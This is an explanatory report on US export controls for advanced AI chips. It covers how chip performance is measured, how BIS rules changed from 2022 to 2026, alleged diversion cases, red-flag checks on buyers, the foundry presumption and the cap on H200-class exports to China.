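# Accounting for diverted AI chips and compute under export controls

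## Which chips are controlled and how they reach a buyer

The United States restricts who may buy the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors used in data centres to train and run AI models. The best known are designed by the American company Nvidia. A seller generally needs a licence to send them to China, to certain other countries, or to a company with a Chinese parent. The licence comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS (2023) says the aim is to restrict China's ability to obtain "critical technologies to modernize its military capabilities".

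Some controlled chips are diverted, meaning they reach a place, user or use for which the rules did not allow their export. Accounting for them means establishing which chips went where and how much computing power they provide, often from records that someone had good reason to falsify.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

For goods, BIS defines an export as a shipment out of the United States. Its *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. Its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. The end user is the person or company that finally receives and uses the chips, not a reseller or shipper. A company abroad that sells a rack of servers to the tenant next door has therefore made an in-country transfer, even if the servers never move.

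According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)*, a US-origin item stays subject to the EAR however many times its owners reexport, transfer or sell it. Whether a particular sale needs a licence depends on the item's classification, its destination, the buyer and the intended use, so each new seller has to check again. A distributor in Germany may need no licence to sell a server to a German hospital, but need one to sell the same server to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing.

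Many of these chips never enter the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and a finished H100 can go from Taiwan to a server factory and on to a customer in a third country. BIS claims authority over the chip through the foreign direct product rule, which covers items made abroad with certain US technology or software, or in a plant that is itself a product of such technology. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to destinations worldwide. BIS kept that scope when it rewrote other parts of the controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

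### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip needs a licence depends first on arithmetic. BIS uses a measure it calls total processing performance (TPP), and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical number of multiply-accumulate computations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third) that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each such computation as two operations. The doubled number therefore usually matches the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet, and multiplying that figure by the length in bits of the numbers involved completes the calculation.

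For the H100 the datasheet needs one correction. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the main version of the chip, a number that assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping part of the work when many of the entries in a matrix are zero. BIS counts only dense operations, with nothing skipped. An early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) has a footnote with the conversion: without sparsity, halve the figure. That leaves about 989 trillion, and

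TPP of one H100 ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The 8-bit figures give the same TPP, since the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Where the results differ by bit length, BIS uses the highest. Anyone who overlooks the sparsity footnote will calculate a TPP twice the true value for each chip.

A chip falls into the stricter of two control classes if its TPP is at least 4,800. An H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into this class if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic silicon in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test covers small chips that a buyer could wire together to do the work of a large one. The second class covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from both classes if they were not designed or marketed for data centres,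 so most gaming cards do not need a licence under these provisions.

Analysts who add up whole fleets of chips prefer a different unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as the number of H100s that would supply it. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, divides a chip's peak speed on dense 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that cannot work at 8 bits, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed. Dividing a chip's TPP by the H100's usually gives the same ratio, and one H100-equivalent is about 15,800 TPP.

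The H100-equivalent leaves out a good deal, above all memory. Nvidia's H100 NVL performs about 84 per cent as many 8-bit operations as the main version of the H100, so it counts as 0.84 of an H100-equivalent, but it has more memory (94 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (3.9 terabytes per second against 3.35). It may therefore be the better choice for running a large model rather than training one. Epoch AI describes the measure as an imperfect proxy, and *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) adds memory and the links between chips to the comparison. The choice of measure can change estimates of growth considerably. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts the growth of capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A total in H100-equivalents also doesn't distinguish chips in use from chips still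 in their crates.

### From the designer to the cloud customer

Nvidia designs the H100, TSMC makes the silicon, and a packaging plant joins the silicon to its memory. As the foundry, TSMC knows the designer, the design and the number of wafers it has processed, but it ordinarily has no reason to know who will own the finished chip. BIS requires a foundry or packager that exports an advanced logic chip to presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the company can show otherwise, for instance with a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved. This rule helps to stop a restricted company from ordering chips of its own design through a third party, but it does not help to locate an H100 after it leaves the factory.

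Nvidia sells the chips to server makers, typically for machines that hold four or eight of them. A server maker can record which chips went into which machine, and it knows who ordered the machine. The H100 then travels inside the server, and the shipping papers may describe the server without listing its chips. Nvidia depends largely on what its customers report.

A distributor comes next and sees a purchase order, a delivery address and a payment. The freight forwarder, who arranges transport, sees a box and a description of its contents. Neither can see whether the buyer opens the box. The data centre operator has physical access to the machine, so its staff can read the serial number and monitor how much power it draws. The cloud customer comes last. They rent time on the H100 over the internet and usually never learn which physical chip did the work. The operator knows that customer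 as an account, a payer and a set of network addresses. It may not know who owns the customer, or whether the customer has lent the account to someone else.

The chip itself most often drops out of sight between the distributor and the data centre, when a company that is not the real end user takes delivery. That, at least, is the pattern in three US prosecutions that Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes:

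- In the case that prosecutors call Operation Gatekeeper, a network allegedly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Straw purchasers posed as the customers, and workers in US warehouses allegedly replaced the maker's labels with an invented brand and declared the goods as "adapters" and the like. One defendant has pleaded guilty.
- Prosecutors allege that four people used a Florida company, Janford Realtor, to buy chips for China with fake contracts that named end users in Malaysia and Thailand.
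- The two people behind ALX Solutions, a California company, allegedly shipped through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia and named the forwarders as the final recipients. The company had come into being 20 days after the licence requirement began, and it failed an end-use check, an inquiry by US officials into whether an exported item is where it should be, in Singapore.

In the first two cases, the records allegedly contained a false name before the goods left the United States, so a perfect customs record abroad would only have repeated it. Apart from the guilty plea, these are allegations. The cases also cover only schemes that investigators found, and a diversion from inside a working data centre, with a real operator and real electricity bills, might be much harder to notice.

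### Four cases that are easy to confuse

When a shipment cannot be found, or a Chinese company turns out to be using American chips, smuggling is one explanation among several.

In physical smuggling, someone ships a controlled chip without a licence to a country or buyer for which one is required, and the recipient gets the hardware itself. The relabelled boxes in Operation Gatekeeper are an example, if the allegations are right.

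A poorly documented lawful resale can leave the same gap in the records. For example, a reseller in Poland might sell its servers to another Polish business without needing a licence, note no serial numbers and then close. The failure to keep records may itself be an offence, since the EAR require exporters to retain them for five years, but the chips may be in ordinary use nearby. Such a sale is a possible diversion because nobody can confirm the buyer, the location or the use, and nobody has proved smuggling.

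Remote use leaves every chip at its recorded location, so a count of missing chips would not detect it. A data centre outside China owns its H100s lawfully and rents them to a company that could not have bought them. For years this was generally legal. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. Large-scale rentals like this have required a licence since November 2026. It is disputed whether some earlier rentals were violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of past deployments "significant but contestable".

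Some sales were never restricted, because the chip was below the thresholds or the sale came before the rule. Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips, was lawful to sell in China until the rules changed in October 2023, so an H800 in a Chinese data centre today may have been bought legally. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on some older models, and it has since licensed chips for China, including Nvidia's H200. These chips are not diverted either, as long as the buyer keeps to the licence terms. An estimate that counts every American AI chip in China as diverted will therefore be too high.

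### The rules since 2022

An auditor has to judge each sale by the rules in force on its date. BIS released the first controls on October 7, 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages. The rule created a new classification for advanced computing chips and required a licence to send them to China. Originally, a chip was covered only if both its processing power and the speed of its links were above set limits, so the H800, which had slower links, was not covered.

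In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with the simpler TPP and density thresholds, effective November 17. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China to countries in three of the EAR's country groups, with exceptions for close partners. One of these groups, Country Group D:5, consists of the countries under US arms embargo, including China. BIS also began requiring a licence anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in an unrestricted country.

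The Biden administration went much further in its last week, when BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any end user in any destination, with some exceptions. It also controlled the weights (learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced AI models. BIS argued that a global requirement was crucial to preventing diversion, and cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule.

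Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported that on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The formal notice came eighteen months later. Until then the text stayed in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied, particularly those that repeated older BIS guidance. For sales in that period, the regulations therefore contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had publicly said it would not apply.

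BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the rescission formal on November 19, 2026. The same rule restored the licence requirements for the country groups covered in 2023, added one for five more countries that BIS considers prone to diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), and introduced the control on remote access. It took effect on publication.

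## Checking a buyer and deciding when a sale is a possible diversion

Whether a seller of AI chips needs a licence depends on facts the order may not mention, such as who owns the buyer and who will use the chips. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on May 13, 2025, lists eleven red flags and seven recommended checks. A red flag is a fact about a transaction that obliges the seller to inquire further before going ahead. The checks are advice for vetting new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of US allies.

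### From the company's name to its power supply

The seller first checks that the buyer exists. BIS suggests asking a new customer for its full name, contact details, website and business licence, and looking up its date of incorporation. A company formed after October 2022, when the controls began, deserves a closer look because it may have been set up to evade them.

Two of the red flags also use October 2022 as a cutoff. One applies to a customer that received no advanced chips before then, and the other to a customer that did but has received far more since. By late 2026, much of the industry fits one of these descriptions, because young companies have no earlier history and most established buyers have bought more as demand for AI has grown. Either flag is a reason to start asking questions, but it is only weak evidence of diversion.

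The seller should next check the buyer's address. BIS lists as red flags a virtual office, a law office, a shipping company, and a home address if the order is too big for personal use and the buyer gives no other location. A sale is also suspicious if the paperwork names a freight forwarder, a mail centre or a shop unrelated to electronics as the final recipient. The seller should compare the address with the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties, since sharing premises with a listed company is another red flag. A match is weak evidence in an office tower that houses hundreds of registered companies. The buyer's website may help more. BIS tells sellers to look for companies with hardly any presence online, and for differences between the English version of a site and versions in other languages.

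The seller needs the address where the servers will be installed, because the delivery address shows only where they will be delivered. BIS counts an unknown installation address as a red flag.

The seller then traces the buyer's owners up to the ultimate parent company and finds out where that company has its headquarters. It is a red flag if the buyer refuses to say or answers incompletely. BIS strengthened this check in November 2026 as part of the new control on remote access. It requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries.

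The next check is the buyer's business purpose. In the Janford Realtor case, a seller might well have asked why a company whose name suggests real estate wanted data-centre processors. BIS suggests that customers state whether they will use the chips, keep them in stock, rent out their computing power or resell them, and that those who plan to resell name the next buyer. If a cloud provider can't affirm that none of its users are headquartered in China, that is a red flag wherever the provider is located.

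The intended use of the chips can also create a licence requirement. In a policy statement, BIS (2025) said that a seller may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also warned that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they have broken no rule. Parties on that list can receive specified exports only under a licence, which BIS often refuses.

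Last, the seller checks whether the named data centre could run the servers ordered. BIS treats it as a red flag if the data centre cannot affirm that it has enough electricity, cooling and floor space. The guidance recommends a written attestation that the end user has permission to operate at the site and that the site can run the type of server ordered. BIS describes a visit by the supplier or an independent certified auditor as best practice, so a seller who accepts the attestation alone has still followed the basic advice.

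BIS also says that data centres able to run advanced servers at 10 megawatts or more merit extra scrutiny, because they could supply a large amount of computing power to train models for companies in countries of concern. Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts would run about 980 of them, or some 7,800 chips, before any allowance for cooling. Chips in a data centre this large may stay at the location given in the paperwork while a customer in China uses them over the internet. The red flag about infrastructure covers a different risk, because a site with too little power suggests that the chips will end up somewhere else.

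### Where the parent company has its headquarters

Since 2023, BIS had required exporters to get a licence to sell chips abroad to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the more powerful class of chips to a different part of the EAR, next to the new worldwide licence requirement. After BIS said it would not enforce that rule, exporters were unsure for a year from May 2025 whether the older requirement still applied.

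BIS answered on May 31, 2026, with guidance that restated the headquarters test. The requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS had never stopped applying it. Its non-enforcement policy covered only licence requirements based on destination, and only for sales that did not involve a company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in one of those countries. An auditor who finds a January 2026 sale to the Dutch subsidiary of a Beijing company should therefore expect to find a licence, even if the seller believed at the time that it needed none. The guidance did not require operators of genuine data centres to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

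The test depends on where a company is headquartered, not on who owns its shares, so a company that is 30 per cent owned by Chinese investors would pass if its headquarters and ultimate parent were in Singapore. CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (December 4, 2026) describes a harder case in Southeast Asia, involving a company that is partly owned by the Chinese government and works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. This partial ownership does not establish where the ultimate parent is, but the November 2026 rule now requires an exporter to look into it.

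BIS also has a rule about who owns the buyer, but it is suspended. Normally the Entity List restricts only the companies named on it, so a listed company's subsidiary under another name can buy what its parent cannot, unless some other control applies. The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50 per cent or more, alone or together. A seller that knew a listed party owned some of its customer had to find out how much, or get a licence if it could not. In November 2025, after the rule had been in force for about six weeks, BIS suspended it for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. Sellers who want to be ready for the rule's return have to collect ownership percentages before then.

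The headquarters test and the affiliates rule barely apply to sales inside the United States, because shipping a server from one Californian address to another is not an export. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) gave an example on November 25. According to Deutscher's *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (2026), C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that tracks sanctions violations, did the analysis at the broadcaster's request.

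One of the two companies is RiCloud AI of San Jose, which belongs to Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings of Shenzhen. CBS found that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and that Nvidia counts sales to it as domestic in its filings (Faisal 2026, *CBS Investigation*). In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky, for $120 million. Deutscher puts the Taiwanese company's profit for the previous year at $609,000, so the deal is worth nearly 200 times that.

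BIS's guidance would have prompted questions about RiCloud's date of incorporation, its parent's headquarters and its customer's line of business. The ownership was not well hidden, since Yuxing is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. But these findings about ownership and an odd customer do not show that any chip was diverted. US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation, according to *CBS* (2026), a summary of the investigation by the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Whether the lease needs a licence would depend on where the servers go and who uses them.

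The other company, Aivres, used to share the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur. Kommersant reports that it changed its name after the United States blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres is not on the blacklist, and it holds the highest tier of Nvidia partnership. Between April 2024 and February 2026, it exported about $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, according to a *New York Times* analysis of trade records cited by CBS. The recipients included Megaspeed, a cloud company that BIS added to the Entity List in November 2026. The Justice Department is investigating allegations that Megaspeed got around the controls to obtain chips for use by China.

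A seller who checked only names against the Entity List would have cleared Aivres. Tracing its owners would have led to Inspur, but that ownership would not have made a domestic sale require an export licence. It was still a reason to ask where the servers were going next. CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing, and what Nvidia knew about its customers is in dispute.

### When doubt amounts to knowledge

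The EAR forbid a company to proceed with a transaction if it knows that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. Under part 772, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, not just certainty, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. BIS calls the avoidance of facts self-blinding. A sales director who tells staff not to ask about end users is not protected by the resulting lack of information.

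BIS's older general guidance lets a seller rely on what a customer says unless there are red flags or a rule specifically requires a check. If there is a red flag, BIS says the seller should investigate the end use, the end user and the country of destination, and ask for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence if it cannot resolve the matter. If the seller goes ahead anyway and the chips later turn up in Shenzhen, the record of the unresolved red flag in its files becomes evidence that it was aware of a high probability of diversion.

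The strength of that evidence depends on the flag. Shipping to a two-year-old company that had just changed its website would show little about the seller's awareness, because so many honest firms fit that description. But if the buyer refused to name the end user, gave a freight forwarder as the final recipient and offered to pay well over the market price, a seller who shipped anyway would have trouble arguing that it was unaware of a possible diversion.

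An unverified sale is a possible diversion, not a proven one. A data centre may refuse visitors because its other tenants insist on secrecy, a reseller's records may disappear when it goes bankrupt, or a foreign government may not allow American officials to visit. "Possible diversion" is not a legal category in the EAR, and the label doesn't indicate what the seller knew. Good forgeries can deceive a careful seller, so chips can be diverted without the seller's knowledge. A seller can also recklessly ignore several red flags and still ship to an honest buyer.

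A seller can be liable for a violation it did not know about. If an export needed a licence because of its destination or the location of the buyer's headquarters, and the seller had none, BIS can impose a civil penalty even if the seller was deceived. The seller's state of mind matters most where the licence requirement itself depends on knowledge, as with the controls on military end uses, and in deciding how serious the case is.

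### The Unverified List

Under section 744.15 of the EAR, BIS may add a foreign party to the Unverified List when US officials cannot complete an end-use check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control. For example, the party may be unable to show what became of the goods, officials may fail to find it at its address, or the host government may not cooperate. A listing means that BIS cannot vouch for the party, but it is not a finding that the party diverted anything.

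A listing has three main consequences for trade:

- Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions, the standing permissions in the EAR that replace an individual licence, for sales that involve the party.
- For goods that need no licence, the exporter must first obtain a signed statement. In it the listed party gives its physical address, declares the end use, end user and country of destination, and promises not to put the goods to a prohibited use or pass them to a prohibited user. It also agrees to cooperate with end-use checks and to hand over records.
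- The exporter must file export data with the US government for shipments to the party, including small ones that would otherwise need no filing.

In the signed statement, the party that BIS could not check commits to a particular end use and to an inspection. The statement does not verify anything, because it rests on that party's word, but it is easier to pursue a party that made a false statement than one that made none. If the export needs a licence anyway, the exporter applies for one and does not need the statement.

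Until October 2022, a company could stay on the Unverified List indefinitely. BIS then adopted a policy aimed at governments that prevent end-use checks. If the host government has not allowed officials to complete a check within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the check is still incomplete 60 days after the listing, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. The government agencies that decide on Entity List additions still have to agree to the move.

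A company can therefore, by design, lose access to American goods because of what its government does. In China, US officials depend on the Ministry of Commerce to arrange visits, so even a willing company may be unable to let them in. In December 2022, about two months after the change, BIS took some two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List because China had allowed the checks. It moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed checks on them. The policy seems to have persuaded China, which wanted continued trade, to let inspectors in. It also means that a customer on the Unverified List may be on the Entity List a few months later, perhaps before the seller has shipped the whole order.

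### A presumption for foundries

BIS's foundry rule of January 2025 reverses the burden of proof. Foundries and packagers must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the stricter control class, even if nobody has found a red flag.

BIS explained why red flags had not been enough. Foundries had been told to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. A customer could also order a chip just below the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from examining the design file, and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. BIS therefore based the presumption on facts that manufacturers can check themselves,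 above all the production process and the number of transistors. It covers logic chips made with a 16 or 14 nanometre process or finer.

A foundry can overcome the presumption that a chip is controlled if BIS has approved the chip's designer. The original list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Tesla, Boeing and the payments company Block. Approval lets the foundry rely on the designer's own classification of the chip, but it does not exempt the chip from control. An Nvidia H100, for example, still needs a licence wherever the rules require one.

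Smaller designers could become "authorized" another way, by giving the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter, if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries and no parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The foundry fills in a vetting form with questions about the designer's legitimacy, any matches on the screening list, and warning signs, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a party that seems to be overpaying. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag. From April 13, 2026, the rule gave this status only to designers that had applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after they applied.

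A low transistor count can also overcome the presumption. The foundry may treat the finished product as outside the stricter class if the foundry, or one of 24 packaging companies that BIS initially approved, confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

In November 2026 BIS narrowed these routes. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects foundries and packagers that handle chips from designers who are neither approved nor authorised, and it depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS says it reduced the options for designers in places that face a licence requirement for AI chips, which now include Malaysia and Singapore. The South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times* (2026) reported that BIS had sharply cut back the route through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced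 chips through shell companies in third countries. It also reported worries that Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging firms would suffer.

The foundry presumption applies to new chip designers before anyone has tried to check them, whereas companies are added to the Unverified List after officials have tried to check them and failed. A new designer must then overcome the presumption. BIS could justify this more easily for foundries than for distributors, since only a handful of companies in the world can manufacture such chips and each has technical evidence in its own factory. A distributor has no comparable way to tell whether a customer is honest.

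### One order, several outcomes

In an invented example, Almenara Systems, a reseller in Valencia, asks an American server maker for 64 servers with eight H100s each, or 512 chips. At 15,800 TPP per chip, the order totals about 8.1 million TPP. Almenara registered as a company five months ago, its address is a virtual office, and its website has one page. The company says the servers are for "a European cloud customer".

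The seller puts the order on hold immediately. Under BIS's guidance, a seller should look into the company's age, the virtual office, the thin website and the unknown installation address, though all of this could easily be true of an honest start-up. Advanced chips generally don't need a licence for export to Spain, so whether this order needs one depends on the people behind it. The seller asks for the names of Almenara's owners, the cloud customer's name and ultimate parent, the data centre's address and the amount of power reserved there.

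The last of these is simple to test. At 10.2 kilowatts each, 64 servers draw up to about 650 kilowatts, and cooling and other overheads might raise that to 850. A data centre that has reserved 200 kilowatts for this customer could run about 15 of the servers, which leaves 49 without an obvious site. The total is well below BIS's 10-megawatt marker, but an order of this size can still be a diversion.

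| What the seller finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The customer is a Spanish company with a Spanish parent. The data centre confirms the contract and a megawatt of available power, and an auditor has seen the site. | Sell, and keep the evidence. |
| The data centre confirms the contract, but with only 200 kilowatts. | Hold until someone explains where the other 49 servers will run. |
| The customer rents out computing power and will not say whether its own clients have Chinese headquarters. | Hold. If the answer never comes, ask BIS for an advisory opinion or decline the order. |
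| The customer is a Spanish subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. | Apply for a licence, and ship nothing until BIS grants it. |
| The servers will go on from Valencia to a Malaysian-owned company in Johor. | Apply for a licence, which Malaysia has required since November 2026. |
| The data centre has never heard of the customer, and the business licence is a forgery. | Refuse. |

A licence application is the right response when the facts are clear and the rules require a licence. It is less useful when the seller doesn't know the facts, because the application has to name the end user. An exporter that names an end user it doesn't believe is the real one makes its position worse. If Almenara will not identify its customer, the seller can't complete the form truthfully, and can either ask BIS for guidance or turn the order down.

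Shipping 15 servers now and the rest later would be reasonable if the customer is building the site in stages and can show when the extra power will arrive. If the customer's identity is still in doubt, a smaller shipment involves fewer chips but carries the same legal risk. The seller should continue the inquiry even though Almenara pays in advance, because an unusual willingness to pay is not evidence of a legitimate end use.

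### What suspicion costs honest newcomers

Almost every new company looks suspicious on some of these measures, and most are presumably honest. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 new resellers place orders and 20 of them intend to divert the chips. A screen based on company age, address and website stops 18 of the 20, an excellent result, but also stops 15 per cent of the 980 honest firms, or 147. If the seller refused all 165 orders, it would turn away about eight honest firms for every diverter.

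Suppose the seller checks the 165 more closely, by visiting the data centre and tracing the owners. If this clears 90 per cent of the honest firms and mistakenly clears three of the 18 diverters, about 15 honest firms and 15 diverters remain, so a refusal would be right about half the time. The real rates are unknown, and a diverter who gets past the first screen may also be good at getting past the next. Still, the calculation supports holding an order when a quick check flags it, and refusing it only if it fails a more thorough one.

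The more demanding tests are also harder to fake. BIS has published its red flags, so a smuggler can read them, rent a proper office, pay for a bilingual website and buy a dormant company that dates from 2015. It is much harder to produce a building with a megawatt of spare power and staff who confirm the contract. Still, an inspector who sees a suitable room before the sale cannot confirm that the chips will arrive there. As RiCloud illustrates, a well-financed company with a genuine business can also pass every test of whether it exists, but those tests don't establish who owns it or whom it serves.

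There is a good case for treating new buyers strictly. After the authorities expose a smuggler's company, the smuggler can set up another, and can keep doing so if sellers treat each new company as having a clean record. An honest buyer loses some weeks of use when a sale is delayed, but a seller can rarely recover diverted chips. The seller is also in the best position to ask questions before delivery, while the buyer still has a reason to answer.

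Formal approval tends to favour companies that are already large. When BIS and other agencies drew up the first lists for the foundry rule, they considered a company's record of compliance and whether it had a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips, neither of which a start-up can have. BIS made some allowance for this. A designer that has yet to make a chip may apply if it has credible plans, and a rejected application creates no new licence requirement. But because authorised status is limited to 180 days, a slow government decision can put a designer back under the presumption. A company that wants to leave the Unverified List or the Entity List must also petition, and BIS estimates that each request takes 15 hours to prepare. That is a small burden for a firm with a legal department, and losing customers during the wait probably costs it far more.

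Sellers may also find it cheaper to avoid a whole region than to check each buyer in it. In late November 2026 Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a *Financial Times* report that Deutscher cites. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Some of the affected buyers might have qualified for a licence, or not needed one because their parent companies were American.

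The same rule has also created more sales that need checking. Deutscher also cites a CNBC report that companies had put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia chips up for sale since BIS announced its controls on remote access, including thousands of B300s apparently meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Each resale requires new checks, and the seller may be a data centre company that has never had to investigate a buyer.

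## What exporters must certify, and how an unverifiable transfer affects their permission to sell

BIS gives permission for particular chips, buyers or sites, so a company can hold a licence to supply one customer and fail to get one for the next. The United States does not certify companies as trustworthy exporters of AI chips. The EAR do not require exporters to register, though the separate US rules for arms do.

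BIS's list of approved chip designers is the closest thing to a general approval, but it only lets a foundry rely on a listed designer's classification of its own chips. In an April 9, 2026 rule, BIS (2026) postponed the April 13 cutoff for the easier "authorized" route, which delayed the limits due to begin that day.

Permission to sell comes in several forms. An exporter can apply for a licence, which involves making statements to BIS and accepting any conditions it attaches. A data centre can get advance approval as a validated end user, and suppliers can then ship to it without individual licences. Some other sales need no licence as long as someone reports them.

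### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

Before 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless there was a strong reason to approve them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this on January 15 with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing power as the H100 (a TPP of about 15,800) but faster memory, qualifies. The newer B200 does not, because its TPP is about 36,000.

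The policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. A shipment directly from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, as does a sale to a Chinese company's data centre in Frankfurt. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on its way to China, which creates a US export record and lets a laboratory test it.

To get case-by-case review, the applicant has to provide nine certifications with its application or commit to submitting them before export. Otherwise the presumption of denial applies.

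The applicant certifies that the exports will not delay any order from a US customer for use in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This covers all of the applicant's advanced chips, including models it does not want to export. The applicant also certifies that the exports will not take up foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. An exporter can support the first statement with its order book, but no sales record can settle the second, because it depends on what TSMC would otherwise have made. Congress had considered a similar idea in the GAIN AI Act, which would have given US buyers first refusal on advanced chips. The Senate passed it in its defence bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out.

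**The 50 per cent cap.** The applicant must give BIS evidence that exports will stay within this limit:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

Both totals are for the same chip, and the US total runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. If US customers have received 400,000 chips with a TPP of 15,800 each, the US total is 6.32 billion TPP and the cap is 3.16 billion, or 200,000 chips. At the cap, buyers in China and Macau would have a third of the 600,000 chips sold in the three places. If those buyers already had 150,000, an application for another 60,000 would exceed the cap by 10,000, and US sales would have to grow by 20,000 for the application to meet it.

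BIS's introduction to the rule describes the cap as a share of the product shipped, while the regulation counts TPP. The two methods give the same limit for a single model. They could differ if an exporter treated a slower version of a chip as the same product, because the exporter could then send more than 200,000 of the slower chips. But the regulation identifies the product by its specifications, which suggests that a slower version needs its own US total.

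Calculating the cap correctly requires an accurate record of US sales. If 40,000 of the 400,000 chips had moved on to Southeast Asia, the true US total would be 360,000 and the cap 180,000. An exporter that had sent 200,000 to China would be 20,000 over the limit without knowing it. This could easily happen, since US companies such as Aivres buy servers at home and export them. The cap also appears to cover all exporters' combined shipments of a chip to China and Macau. If so, a server maker would need its competitors' figures to be sure its own statement was correct, and only the chip's designer or BIS is likely to have them.

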